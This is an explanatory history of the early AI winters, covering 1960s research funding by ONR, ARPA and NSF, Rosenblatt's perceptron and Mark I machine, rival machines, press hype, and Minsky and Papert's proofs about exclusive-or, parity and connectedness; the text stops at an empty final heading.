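# The AI Winters: the Perceptrons Critique, the Funding Cuts and the Attempts to Measure Them

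## What is an AI winter, and who did and paid for AI research in the 1960s?

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research, and interest in it, fall sharply. The usual chronology has two. The first runs from about 1974 to 1980, when government agencies in Britain and the United States reportedly cut their support for AI. The second begins in 1987, with the collapse of a young industry that sold AI software and special computers to run it, and lasts until the early 1990s or later. Many accounts add smaller episodes. In 1966 a critical report led American agencies to stop paying for machine translation. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of an early learning machine. In the usual telling, the book ended research on such machines for more than a decade.

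The dates of the AI winters are imprecise. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) places the first winter in "the 1970s" and the start of the second in "the late 1980s". The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), quotes an online summary that ended the second winter in 1993, while other accounts extend it to 2000. Hardly anyone disputes that something collapsed in the late 1980s, but the first winter is less certain. The phrase "AI winter" itself became common only after a panel discussion at a 1984 conference, and Haigh suspects that online summaries did more than historians to establish the first one.

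The definition also combines funding and interest, which need not fall together. A few famous laboratories can lose their funding while the number of people in the field keeps growing. Working out whose funding and whose interest fell requires knowing who did AI research in the 1960s and who paid for it.

### Two ways to recognise a letter

AI got its name from a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which the Rockefeller Foundation supported with $7,500. Over the following decade, researchers pursued two different approaches. In symbolic AI, a program manipulates symbols (words, logical formulas, descriptions of objects) by explicit rules. Connectionism uses neural networks, which are systems of simple connected units whose connection strengths, or weights, change during training.

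Suppose a machine has to decide whether a printed letter is an A. The letter falls on a grid of 400 light sensors. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used the same number in his perceptron, the best-known neural network of the period.

A programmer of the symbolic school would start by writing a rule that an A is two long strokes that lean together and meet at the top, joined partway down by a short bar. The program would search the grid for strokes, record each one as a symbol with a position and a slope, and check the record against the rule. It would fail to recognize an A with a rounded top until the programmer added another rule. But anyone could read the rule and see which condition the letter had failed to meet.

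A connectionist would train a network to recognize an A instead of writing a description of one. Signals from the sensors pass through weighted connections, the network adds them up, and it outputs "A" if the total exceeds a threshold. At first the weights are arbitrary and the outputs are no better than chance. The trainer shows the network many letters, and after each wrong output a fixed procedure shifts the weights slightly toward values that would have given the right one. If training succeeds, the network sorts letters correctly, including some that were not among the examples. Training produces a large set of numbers, and no single number has to correspond to a feature such as the crossbar of the A.

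Recognizing letters suits neural networks, so the example favors them. Symbolic researchers mostly chose other problems, such as chess, puzzles and proofs. By 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working with the programmer Clifford Shaw, had a program that could prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead. The program had no parts resembling neurons. Symbolic researchers deliberately gave learning a low priority. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991) quotes Minsky's 1968 explanation that the field had "agreed to set aside the problem of acquiring knowledge" until it better understood how to represent and use knowledge.

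The symbolic approach also had the practical advantage of using ordinary digital computers, which improved every year, and formal logic, which was already mature. Rosenblatt conceded in 1962 that his side had not yet developed all the mathematics it needed. Olazaran dates the rise of symbolic AI in the United States to between 1955 and 1965, and by the end of that period its leaders were the establishment. Minsky, Newell, Simon and John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", founded the three leading laboratories, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. All four won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, in its first ten years.

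### Small grants from the Navy

Early AI research was cheap. McCarthy and Minsky started their project at MIT in 1957 under a spoken agreement with the director of a military-funded electronics laboratory, who gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. The Air Force supported Newell and Simon through the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for it.

Rosenblatt's money came mainly from the Office of Naval Research (ONR), whose job since 1946 had been to keep scientists working on military problems as they had during the war. ONR left decisions to its programme managers, who backed individual scientists they thought promising. Marshall Yovits, the manager who handled Rosenblatt's funding in the late 1950s and early 1960s, later told Olazaran that ONR rarely supported big projects and tried to help key scientists get their work going. Another manager,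 Marvin Denicoff, told Olazaran he remembered sums of $40,000 or $50,000, when the Pentagon's research agency could hand out hundreds of thousands or even millions.

These recollections date from some twenty years after the events, and one older piece of testimony does not fit them well. At a tribute after Rosenblatt's death in 1971, a colleague at Cornell University said that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had received "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" in research grants. Rosenblatt also worked on memory in rats and on astronomy, so the colleague may have been adding up grants from several agencies. Denicoff's figure probably describes a typical ONR award rather than all of Rosenblatt's research funding.

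### Large grants from the Pentagon

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US government created in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, had millions of dollars to spend. In 1962 it opened an office for computing research, the Information Processing Techniques Office, under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. By 1965 that office had $15 million, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing. No other federal agency had as large a budget for computer research, and Licklider divided it among a handful of organisations, as Kita (2003) notes in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*.

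Very little of this began as money for AI as such. Of the first nine organisations that the office funded in 1963, eight had some connection with time-sharing, the technique that lets many people use one computer at once. AI came in as part of the package. The largest package was Project MAC at MIT, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970 and took in Minsky's group. The National Research Council puts its annual budget at $2.3 million and the share for AI at roughly a third, with few specific objectives attached. That makes about $770,000 a year for AI at a single university, or at least fifteen grants of the size that Denicoff remembered. (Another chapter of the same history has MIT's AI laboratory receiving $1 million through Project MAC, with no period given. The two figures agree only if the million covers little more than a year.)

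ARPA held no competition for these funds. Other agencies sent proposals to outside experts for review, but an ARPA programme manager had to convince only the head of the computing office and the director of ARPA. Researchers did not have to promise specific results. Robert Taylor, who took over the office in 1966, could not recall "a single case where we ever funded a single individual's work". He reasoned that a lone researcher could find support in many places, whereas large teams could not. ONR awarded small contracts, and ARPA then funded the promising projects on a larger scale. Rosenblatt never moved from ONR to ARPA funding. Denicoff told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had tried both ARPA and the National Science Foundation without success.

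The same people often gave out research money and received it at different points in their careers. Licklider had taught at MIT before he chose it as the site of Project MAC. He later went back to run the project, then returned to ARPA for a second term. Each head of the office could pick his successor. Haigh grants that this looks "a little too cozy by modern standards", but he calls the early results spectacular, including computer graphics, time-sharing and the beginnings of the Internet.

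Stanford became the second major beneficiary after McCarthy moved there and set up an AI laboratory in 1963. Accounts differ on Carnegie Mellon. The National Research Council counts it with MIT as one of the two early academic centres and dates the growth of its AI work from 1962, while Haigh says that it was not at first at the same level and had won substantial ARPA funding by the 1970s. Olazaran cites an estimate by the sociologist James Fleck that ARPA supplied about 75 percent of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964.

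### The National Science Foundation buys computers

The obvious civilian alternative was the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for basic research across the sciences. It used outside review, supported individual researchers, and had to spread its money around the country. But it had no computing division when it began, and for a long time it treated computers mainly as equipment for physicists and chemists. By 1970 it had committed $66 million to university computing centres.

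In 1967 NSF gathered its computing programmes into one office with a budget of $12.8 million, of which $11.3 million went to support for institutions. The remaining $1.5 million had to cover all other work in computing. AI was a small part of that work, although the office paid for some research on pattern recognition and on programs that prove theorems. A laboratory that lost its ARPA contract in the late 1960s could not have expected NSF to replace the money.

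### Why this made the field fragile

Military funding only partly explains why AI was vulnerable. Military agencies supplied about 80 percent of federal research and development funding in the 1950s, and nearly all of early computing depended on them. But by the mid-1960s most of computing had found customers. Airlines were running reservation systems and businesses were buying IBM's System/360 computers, so a cut in Pentagon funding would have hurt the industry without stopping it.

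AI had nothing comparable to sell. IBM had sent staff to the Dartmouth workshop and supported some of the earliest work, but its interest declined, and around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI. The research needed large, expensive computers, which few universities could buy without a sponsor. Haigh regards the lack of commercial prospects as perhaps the most important weakness, because researchers had to persuade a few rich patrons that spectacular success was close. To do this, they made forecasts that anyone could check later. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be technically able to perform any human function in an organisation in "much less than 25 years".

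A second sponsor had saved an earlier computing project. In the late 1940s ONR was paying for Whirlwind, a computer at MIT whose costs rose until it took up nearly 65 percent of ONR's budget for mathematics research. ONR then planned to cut its annual funding from $1.15 million to $250,000. Whirlwind survived because the Air Force wanted it for air defence and took over most of the bill. Machine translation had no other sponsor to turn to in 1966. The agencies that had paid for the research had also commissioned the critical report, and when they lost faith in the work, American funding dried up.

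ARPA's short chain of command carried a similar risk for AI. A programme needed only two signatures to start, so one or two officials could also end it by changing their minds. Minsky received ARPA money, and the Charles Babbage Institute's *Oral history interview with Marvin L. Minsky* (1989) covers how ARPA's attitude to AI varied from director to director. But ARPA's stable contracts, which ran for several years, also supported graduate students through their doctorates and built research groups large enough to attempt hard problems. The National Research Council credits ARPA with having made AI a discipline. Small, reviewed grants spread over fifty universities might have been safer but achieved much less.

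Neural network research and symbolic AI were vulnerable in different ways. Neural network research had few groups and modest grants, and its best-known figure relied mostly on one naval office for funding. Symbolic AI had far more money, but nearly all of it came from one agency and most of it went to a few places. Each situation has led to a dispute.

The dispute over neural networks is about whether one book, Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, ended the research. It came out in 1969, and little work was done on neural networks in the following decade. The book may have caused the decline. It is also possible that the field, which had so little support, was already failing and the book only came at the end of the decline. The answer depends on what Minsky and Papert proved, and on what the neural network groups were doing and how they were funded in the years before the book.

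The other dispute is whether the winter of the 1970s happened at all. Haigh says it did not, at least for the field as a whole. In his view, the impression of a general decline comes from a few privileged laboratories, whose members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. But those laboratories received most of the money, so a sharp cut there would have been a large cut in AI funding even if hundreds of people elsewhere were joining the field.

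## What was the perceptron, and what was promised for it?

Rosenblatt meant "perceptron" as the name of a family of networks. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he objected to popular writers capitalizing the word, which he considered a generic term like "neutron" or "electron". The book covers networks with several layers and networks with loops, but his group studied the simplest kind most thoroughly. That kind has one layer of trainable weights, and it became the subject of the controversy.

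### How the machine worked

A simple perceptron has three sets of units. The sensory units are light sensors, each either on or off. Each association unit receives signals from a few of these sensors through fixed connections, some of which count +1 and others −1, and it switches on if the total reaches its threshold. For example, an association unit with two positive connections, one negative connection and a threshold of 2 switches on only when light falls on both positive sensors and the negative one stays dark. A response unit adds up the weighted signals from the association units and gives the answer. Training changes only these weights.

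Rosenblatt wired the sensors to the association units at random. Some brain researchers of the time thought the brain's fine wiring was partly random, and he wanted to show that his machine, unlike a digital computer, needed no exact wiring plan. Rosenblatt (1958) complained that many brain models based on symbolic logic were only "logical contrivances for performing particular algorithms".

The response unit follows this formula:

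output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

Here x₁ is 1 if the first association unit is on and 0 if it is off, w₁ is the weight of its connection, and θ (theta) is the threshold of the response unit.

The learning rule changes the weights only after an error. If the output was 0 and should have been 1, the trainer adds a fixed amount to the weight of every association unit that was on. If the output was 1 and should have been 0, the trainer subtracts the same amount. Units that were off contributed nothing to the error, so their weights stay as they are. The trainer can also adjust the threshold by a fixed amount, lowering it when the output was too low and raising it when the output was too high.

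Logical OR is a small task that shows how the rule works. It has two inputs, and the output should be 1 if at least one of them is 1. Suppose both weights and the threshold start at 0 and every correction is 1.

| Pass | Inputs | Weighted sum | Threshold | Output | Correct output | w₁, w₂, θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
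| 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

A fourth pass produces no errors, so training ends after five corrections. The threshold went up and down twice before it settled, because correcting the answer to one example made the answer to another wrong. It isn't obvious that such a process must end.

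### The convergence theorem

Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights gives the right answer for every example, and every example keeps coming back, the perceptron's learning rule will find such a set after finitely many errors, whatever the starting weights. Minsky later said that he had not believed this at first, and that he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

KubeDojo's *The Perceptron*, an online history, credits Albert Novikoff with tightening the proof in 1962. The standard argument also gives a limit on the number of errors. Treat the threshold as one more weight, attached to an input that is always 1, and start with all weights at zero. Let u be a set of weights that solves the task, scaled to length 1. Let γ (gamma) be the smallest margin by which u gets any example right, and let R be the length of the longest example, taken as a list of numbers. Then the number of errors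 is at most

R² / γ²

Each correction adds the misjudged example to the current weights w or subtracts it. This raises the overlap between w and u (the sum of their products, entry by entry) by at least γ, so after k errors the overlap is at least kγ. Because w was wrong about the example, the correction never has a positive overlap with w, so the squared length of w grows by at most R² each time. After k errors the length of w is therefore at most R√k. The overlap between w and u cannot exceed that length, so kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ R²/γ².

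For OR, R² is 3 and the best possible margin is 1/3, so the limit is 27 errors. The run above made five.

The theorem applies only when a solution exists. Otherwise, the weights keep changing forever. Minsky and Papert's book is largely about which tasks have no solution on a machine of reasonable size. Rosenblatt proved that every classification of on-off images can be performed by some perceptron, but his proof uses a separate association unit for every possible image. With 400 sensors that means more than 10¹²⁰ units, and he called the construction uneconomical and of little practical interest.

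The theorem also does not guarantee that training will be fast. The limit depends on γ, which the trainer does not know in advance. If γ is a thousandth of R, the limit is a million corrections, or about five weeks of continuous work at three seconds each. The theorem applies only to images in the training set, although the machine's purpose was to recognise new ones. Rosenblatt acknowledged this in his book, which lists the main deficiencies of three-layer perceptrons as an inability to generalise to new stimuli and an inability to break complex scenes into simpler parts.

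### The Mark I and its error rates

Rosenblatt's group built the room-sized Mark I at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, at the end of the 1950s. According to Hay, Lynch and Smith's *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (1960), its 400 light sensors sat in a 20-by-20 grid where a camera's film would normally go. Behind them were 512 association units and eight response units. Each adjustable weight was a potentiometer, a variable resistor with a shaft turned by a small electric motor. The positions of the 512 shafts were the machine's memory. At full voltage a shaft made about a sixteenth of a turn per minute, and erasing the memory before a new experiment took roughly 20 minutes.

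The operator trained the machine by hand, showing it a pattern, pressing a button and reading the answer from eight lights. For each wrong light, the operator flipped a switch that sent current to the motors of the association units that had contributed to the error. The operator checked the answer again every few seconds and flipped the switch back once the light was right. Because each association unit had only one weight, it normally served only one response unit. If an experiment used all eight response units and divided the association units evenly among them, each response unit had 64.

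Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported what the perceptron recognised in tests that the Navy paid for because it hoped for machines that could search aerial photographs. Murray worked in the group that Rosenblatt had headed at the laboratory. In each test the machine had to respond to one target and ignore everything else. The patterns were upright but could appear anywhere in the field of view.

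| Target | Other patterns shown | Targets detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter X | Nine other letters | 100% | 59% |
| X-shaped cross | Circle, square, triangle, lines, dots | 100% | 17% |
| Circle | Cross, square, triangle, lines, dots | 100% | 29% |
| Ship on a cluttered background | The background alone | 83% | 12% |
| Aircraft in a protective enclosure | Aircraft alone, empty enclosure, sheds and trenches | 92% | 6% |

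In the first row, the machine found every X, but it also gave the "X" response to every E and every O. Murray then improved the results by training the machine to reject some of the other patterns and by letting it look at each image in four positions before deciding. With both changes, the machine trained on the cross made no false alarms in 30 presentations. The machine trained on the circle still responded to half of the squares and half of the triangles, the two shapes it had not been trained to reject. This is the weakness at generalising that Rosenblatt described. When Murray projected two patterns on top of each other, the cross-trained machine detected only 65 percent of its targets from a single look.

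The ship and aircraft results look better than they were. The sensors could not register shades of grey and had too little resolution for real photographs, so the group traced outlines from photographs and filled them in as black silhouettes. The detection rate for the aircraft is based on 12 presentations. Murray called one set of these experiments a "first baby step" toward recognising targets against a background, which seems about right. The Mark I learned from examples and could separate quite different shapes, such as a cross and a circle, but it was a long way from reading letters reliably.

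### Adaline, Madaline and Minos

Two other large US projects, both in California, built machines of this kind. At Stanford University, the electrical engineer Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff made the Adaline (short for "adaptive linear neuron"), a single response unit the size of a small suitcase. According to *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024), the user entered a pattern by flipping 16 switches and, in the first version, also set the weights by turning knobs.

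Widrow and Hoff published their own learning rule in 1960, a few months after Rosenblatt's. The perceptron rule looks only at whether the final answer was right, and every correction has the same size. The Adaline rule looks at the weighted sum before it meets the threshold and makes the correction proportional to the distance from the target:

change in wᵢ = η × (target − weighted sum) × xᵢ

where η (eta) is a small constant. Suppose the target is +1. A sum of −0.1 is a near miss and leads to a correction in proportion to 1.1, while a sum of −3 leads to one in proportion to 4. The rule reduces the average squared error, and in the 1980s researchers extended it into backpropagation, the method that made networks with several trainable layers practical.

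The Madaline combined many Adalines, which voted on the answer. If three out of five voted −1 and the right answer was +1, only one vote had to change, so a control unit picked the Adaline whose weighted sum was closest to the right answer and corrected only that one. The largest Madaline of the early 1960s had 1,000 weights. Each was a "memistor", a resistor about a centimetre long whose resistance changed as metal plated onto it or came off. Widrow wrote in 1963 that his group had finished the first Madaline the night before a technical meeting and shown it sorting complex patterns the next day. They later found that about a quarter of the circuitry was defective, but the training had compensated for the faults.

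Minos, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), began around 1959, when Rosenblatt was travelling the country looking for engineers who could build better adjustable weights. He considered motors and hand-plugged wiring "intolerable solutions for very large systems". Charles Rosen and Ted Brain of SRI took up the problem, with a small grant from ONR and then, in 1960, a larger contract from the US Army. SRI (1960) listed among its tasks a small pattern-recognition machine for feasibility studies. The later Minos stored its 6,600 weights in magnetic cores and was the largest neural network machine of the period.

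Neither Californian group used random wiring. Widrow told Olazaran that random wiring only broke up any structure a pattern had, and that he could never convince Rosenblatt of this. He recalled taking an Adaline to Cornell and using it to solve a small problem that the much bigger Mark I struggled with, though only Widrow's side of the story survives. The SRI group followed new research on vision in cats and frogs, which had found nerve cells that respond to particular features such as lines. In Minos, 100 lenses made 100 copies of the image, and each copy passed through a mask that let through light from one feature. The 100 signals went to 66 trainable units, whose votes decided the outputs, as in the Madaline.

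The better engineering did not clearly produce better recognition. In an early test, Minos had to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 types. It was still making about five errors per pass, or 7 percent, after 75 passes through the slides, when the projector broke down. It had trained on these same slides, so its error rate on new ones would probably have been higher.

### The press event of July 1958

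The public heard about the perceptron before the Mark I existed. In July 1958 ONR held a press event in Washington to announce that it was funding the project. Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704, a $2 million digital computer. After training, the simulated network correctly identified whether squares were on the left or right side of a field in 97 out of 100 trials.

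This was an easy task for a perceptron, which in effect compares images by how many sensors they have in common. Two squares on the left share many sensors, while a square on the left shares none with one on the right. Olazaran argues that the network could not have told squares from triangles of similar size if both had appeared on either side at random. Murray's later tests suggest the limit was less absolute, since the Mark I separated crosses from circles quite well in varied positions, but circles from squares badly.

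The *New York Times* reported that the Navy had revealed the "embryo" of a computer that it expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A second article, on July 13, was headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* connects that headline with the Mark I, but the reporters had seen only the simulation. The *New Yorker* called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain, but noted that nobody had built one yet.

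ONR wanted the attention. Yovits, Rosenblatt's programme manager, took part in the event. He later told Olazaran that a government organisation has to issue press releases to keep public support, that people have a right to know what it is doing, and that publicity for good work led to more support. The Cornell laboratory also welcomed the coverage.

Rosenblatt came to regret the publicity. In the preface to his book, dated March 1961, he wrote that the popular press had covered the perceptron with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and he quoted an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster designed by the Navy. But he thought people had probably done more harm by mistaking the perceptron for an engineering project. He described it as "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition".

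His complaint is only partly fair. The *Times* attributed the forecast about consciousness to the Navy, not to him. But it named him as the source of the predictions that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that handwriting and spoken commands were within reach. In 1959 he described the perceptron in print as "a machine which is capable of having original ideas". He did concede some limits. In a conversation reprinted by punctum books, an interviewer asked what the perceptron was not capable of, and he answered, "Love. Hope. Despair. Human nature, in short." As for the brain model, Murray presented the tests of the Mark I on ships and aircraft in the same month as that preface. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that the vocabulary also oversold the machine, since calling adjustable weights "neurons" implied a direct parallel with the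 brain.

### A robot in *Life* magazine

Symbolic AI had a similar episode in 1970. By then the SRI group had given up Minos and was building Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its actions by symbolic methods. *Life* magazine published an article on Shakey by the journalist Brad Darrach, who quoted Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would reach genius level. Darrach also suggested that the Defense Department might have to hand more and more military decisions to machines.

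Minsky denied the quotations, and the SRI researchers criticised the article heavily. Rosen, whom Darrach had also interviewed, was more relaxed about it. He told Olazaran that it contained a lot of rubbish but had described Shakey pretty well, and that "we got a lot of notoriety from it!" Olazaran suspects that the notoriety helped SRI raise money, though he offers little evidence beyond Rosen's remark.

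Without a recording, nobody can settle what Minsky told Darrach. But the case that symbolic researchers oversold their work doesn't depend on that interview, because Simon had published his 25-year forecast of 1960 under his own name.

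## What did Minsky and Papert prove about perceptrons?

Rosenblatt had proved that a simple perceptron learns any classification for which suitable weights exist. Minsky and Papert asked which classifications those are. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), they remarked that the large literature on perceptrons seemed to contain nothing on this question. The paper already contained most of the theorems that made their book *Perceptrons* famous two years later.

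### A weighted vote

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, described a machine that decides in two stages. First it applies many small tests to an image made of black and white points. Each test, which they called a partial predicate, depends on some of the points and gives 1 or 0. These tests correspond to Rosenblatt's association units. Then the machine takes a weighted vote:

ψ(X) = 1 if α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … > θ, and 0 otherwise

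Here X is the set of black points, the φs (phi) are the partial predicates, the αs are their weights, θ is the threshold and ψ (psi) is the property the machine should detect. Training can change the weights and the threshold but not the partial predicates.

If the partial predicates were unrestricted, a perceptron could compute any property, because a single predicate could compute the whole answer. Minsky and Papert therefore restricted them, mainly by limiting the number of points each one could depend on. The order of a property is the smallest number k for which some weighted vote of partial predicates, each depending on at most k points, computes the property correctly on every image. Whether more than half of an image is black is a property of order 1, because each predicate can check a single point, with equal weights and a threshold of half the number of points.

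A proof that no such vote exists also shows that no training method can find one. The proofs only have to cover one kind of test, the mask, which gives 1 when every point in some group is black. This simplifies them, and it is enough because any other test on the same points can be written as a weighted sum of masks. For example, "point 1 is black and point 2 is white" equals x₁ − x₁x₂, where each x is 1 if its point is black and 0 if it is white.

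### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose that a single threshold unit with weights α and β computes it directly from the inputs. Then four conditions must hold:

- inputs 0, 0 give 0, so 0 ≤ θ
- inputs 1, 0 give 1, so α > θ
- inputs 0, 1 give 1, so β > θ
- inputs 1, 1 give 0, so α + β ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives α + β > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so α + β > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no such weights exist.

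Adding one intermediate unit solves the problem. In a network that Olazaran describes, both inputs connect to the output unit with weights of 1. They also connect with weights of 1 to the intermediate unit, which has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are 1. The intermediate unit connects to the output unit with a weight of −2, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

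| Inputs | Intermediate unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The intermediate unit is a mask on two points, so exclusive-or has order 2. Rosenblatt's perceptron could therefore compute it, given an association unit with the right two connections. The popular claim that a perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or is true only of a machine whose trained weights connect the inputs directly to the output. The problem was also known before Minsky and Papert wrote about it. As Olazaran points out, J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or in a 1961 review to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks.

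### Parity

The parity problem is to decide whether the number of black points is odd. With two points, this is exclusive-or. With more points, the list of inequalities soon becomes unmanageable, so Minsky and Papert used symmetry instead.

Exclusive-or illustrates the idea. Swapping the inputs never changes the answer, so if weights α and β worked, β and α would work too. Their average would also work, because the average of two sums above the threshold is above it, and the average of two sums at or below the threshold is at or below it. So if any solution exists, one exists that gives both inputs the same weight, γ = (α + β)/2. The total is then γ times the number of black points. It would have to be at or below the threshold for 0 black points, above it for 1, and at or below it again for 2, which is impossible because each added point changes the total by the same amount, so it cannot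 rise and then fall.

The group invariance theorem extends this argument to any mathematical group of rearrangements of the points. If the rearrangements never change the answer, and the machine's set of tests stays the same under them, then some solution gives equal weights to all tests that the rearrangements can turn into one another. The proof averages the weights over every rearrangement in the group.

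Rearranging the points of an image doesn't change its parity, so all masks of the same size can share one weight. An image with m black points activates m masks of size 1, m(m − 1)/2 masks of size 2 and, in general, a number of masks of size j that is a polynomial in m of degree j. If the largest mask has size k, the total vote is therefore a polynomial in m of degree at most k. For images with n points in all, the total must cross the threshold as m goes from 0 to 1, again as it goes from 1 to 2, and so on up to n, which makes n crossings. A polynomial of degree k crosses a given level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

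At least one test therefore has to depend on every point in the image. Each association unit in the Mark I had at most 40 incoming connections, but computing parity would have required at least one unit connected to all 400 points.

Three points are enough to show how the weights behave. Give each single-point mask a weight of 1, each two-point mask −2 and the three-point mask 4, with a threshold of 0:

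| Black points | From single-point masks | From two-point masks | From the three-point mask | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 4 cannot be smaller if the total has to be at least 1 for odd images and at most 0 for even ones. Let S(m) be the total for m black points. Solving for the weight of the three-point mask gives

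α₃ = S(3) − 3S(2) + 3S(1) − S(0)

S(3) is at least 1 and 3S(1) is at least 3. Subtracting the totals for even images cannot lower the result, so α₃ is at least 4. For n points, the same calculation shows that the largest weight, ignoring sign, is at least 2ⁿ⁻¹. (Minsky and Papert's figure is 2ⁿ, because they required a gap of 2 between odd and even totals.) The 2ⁿ⁻¹ bound is 524,288 for 20 points and about 10¹²⁰ for 400.

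Weights of this size make the machine impractical. Minsky and Papert concluded that beyond about 20 points no simple analogue device could store the full range of weights. The Mark I was an analogue device that stored each weight as the position of a motor-driven shaft. They also calculated that the weights for parity would take twice as much storage as a list of all the even images.

Training is also slow. The mask on all 20 points switches on only for the all-black image, so the learning rule can change its weight only after an error on that image. If each correction changes the weight by 1, the machine has to get the image wrong at least 524,288 times. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem still applies, but Minsky and Papert thought it gave little assurance, since a machine that tried every possible setting would also find the right one eventually. They wanted to know how much faster a perceptron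 learns than such a machine.

### Connectedness

A figure is connected if any two of its black squares are joined by a path of black squares, each sharing an edge with the next. Connectedness looks like a more natural visual property than parity, and it led to the result Minsky and Papert cared about most.

A grid of seven rows with four squares each shows the difficulty. Rows 1, 3, 5 and 7 are solid black, so the figure is connected exactly when rows 2, 4 and 6 each contain at least one black square. A figure with 4, 1 and 1 black squares in those rows is connected, while one with 3, 3 and 0 is not. Yet in those rows both figures have six black squares, six pairs of black squares in the same row and nine pairs in different rows. After averaging, a perceptron of order 2 can use only these three counts, so it gives both figures the same total. Minsky and Papert used a pair of figures with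 exactly these counts to show that order 2 is too low.

Their general proof uses m bridging rows. Averaging turns the vote into a polynomial in the number of black squares in each row, and this polynomial must exceed the threshold exactly when none of the numbers is 0. They set the number of black squares in row i to (t − (2i − 1))². One row is then empty when t is odd, from 1 to 2m − 1, and no row is empty when t is even, from 0 to 2m. The polynomial in t therefore crosses the threshold 2m times, so its degree is at least 2m. Squaring doubled the degree, so the original order is at least m. A bigger grid has room for more bridging rows, so no fixed order is enough for grids of every size.

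The 1967 proof shows that the order grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points. A note that Minsky and Papert added just before publication raised this to the square root. Mycielski (1972), in *Book Reviews*, reports the same bound from the book, that on an n-by-n grid the order is at least cn for some constant c. Nobody then knew whether it grew in proportion to n², the number of points in the grid. It does on a grid whose opposite edges are joined. Minsky and Papert wrote that on a 100-by-100 grid of that kind, some tests must each depend on "many hundreds of points". They saw little hope that a modest number of randomly wired units, like those in Rosenblatt's machines, would include the right ones.

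Minsky and Papert also tried limiting the distance between the points in a single test, rather than their number. The proof for this case uses only four long figures, which differ only at their two ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing either end joins the pieces into one, but changing both leaves two pieces again. If the ends are far enough apart, no test covers both, so the two changes add to the total independently. The algebra is then the same as for exclusive-or. Each change alone has to push the total over the threshold, so both together push it higher still, and the machine wrongly accepts the last figure as connected.

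An ordinary program can solve both problems with very little memory. For parity, it goes through the points one at a time and flips a single bit at each black one. For connectedness, it scans the grid until it reaches the boundary of a black region, then follows that boundary around. If the boundary passes a point the scan has already covered, the region belongs to a piece the program has already found, and the scan continues. If the program returns to its starting point without passing such a point, it has found a separate piece and reports that the figure is disconnected. It needs to store only two positions, which takes about 40 bits for an image of a million points. Minsky and Papert took this as a sign that connectedness is an inherently serial problem, which a machine cannot settle by combining independent tests in a single step.

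### What perceptrons can do

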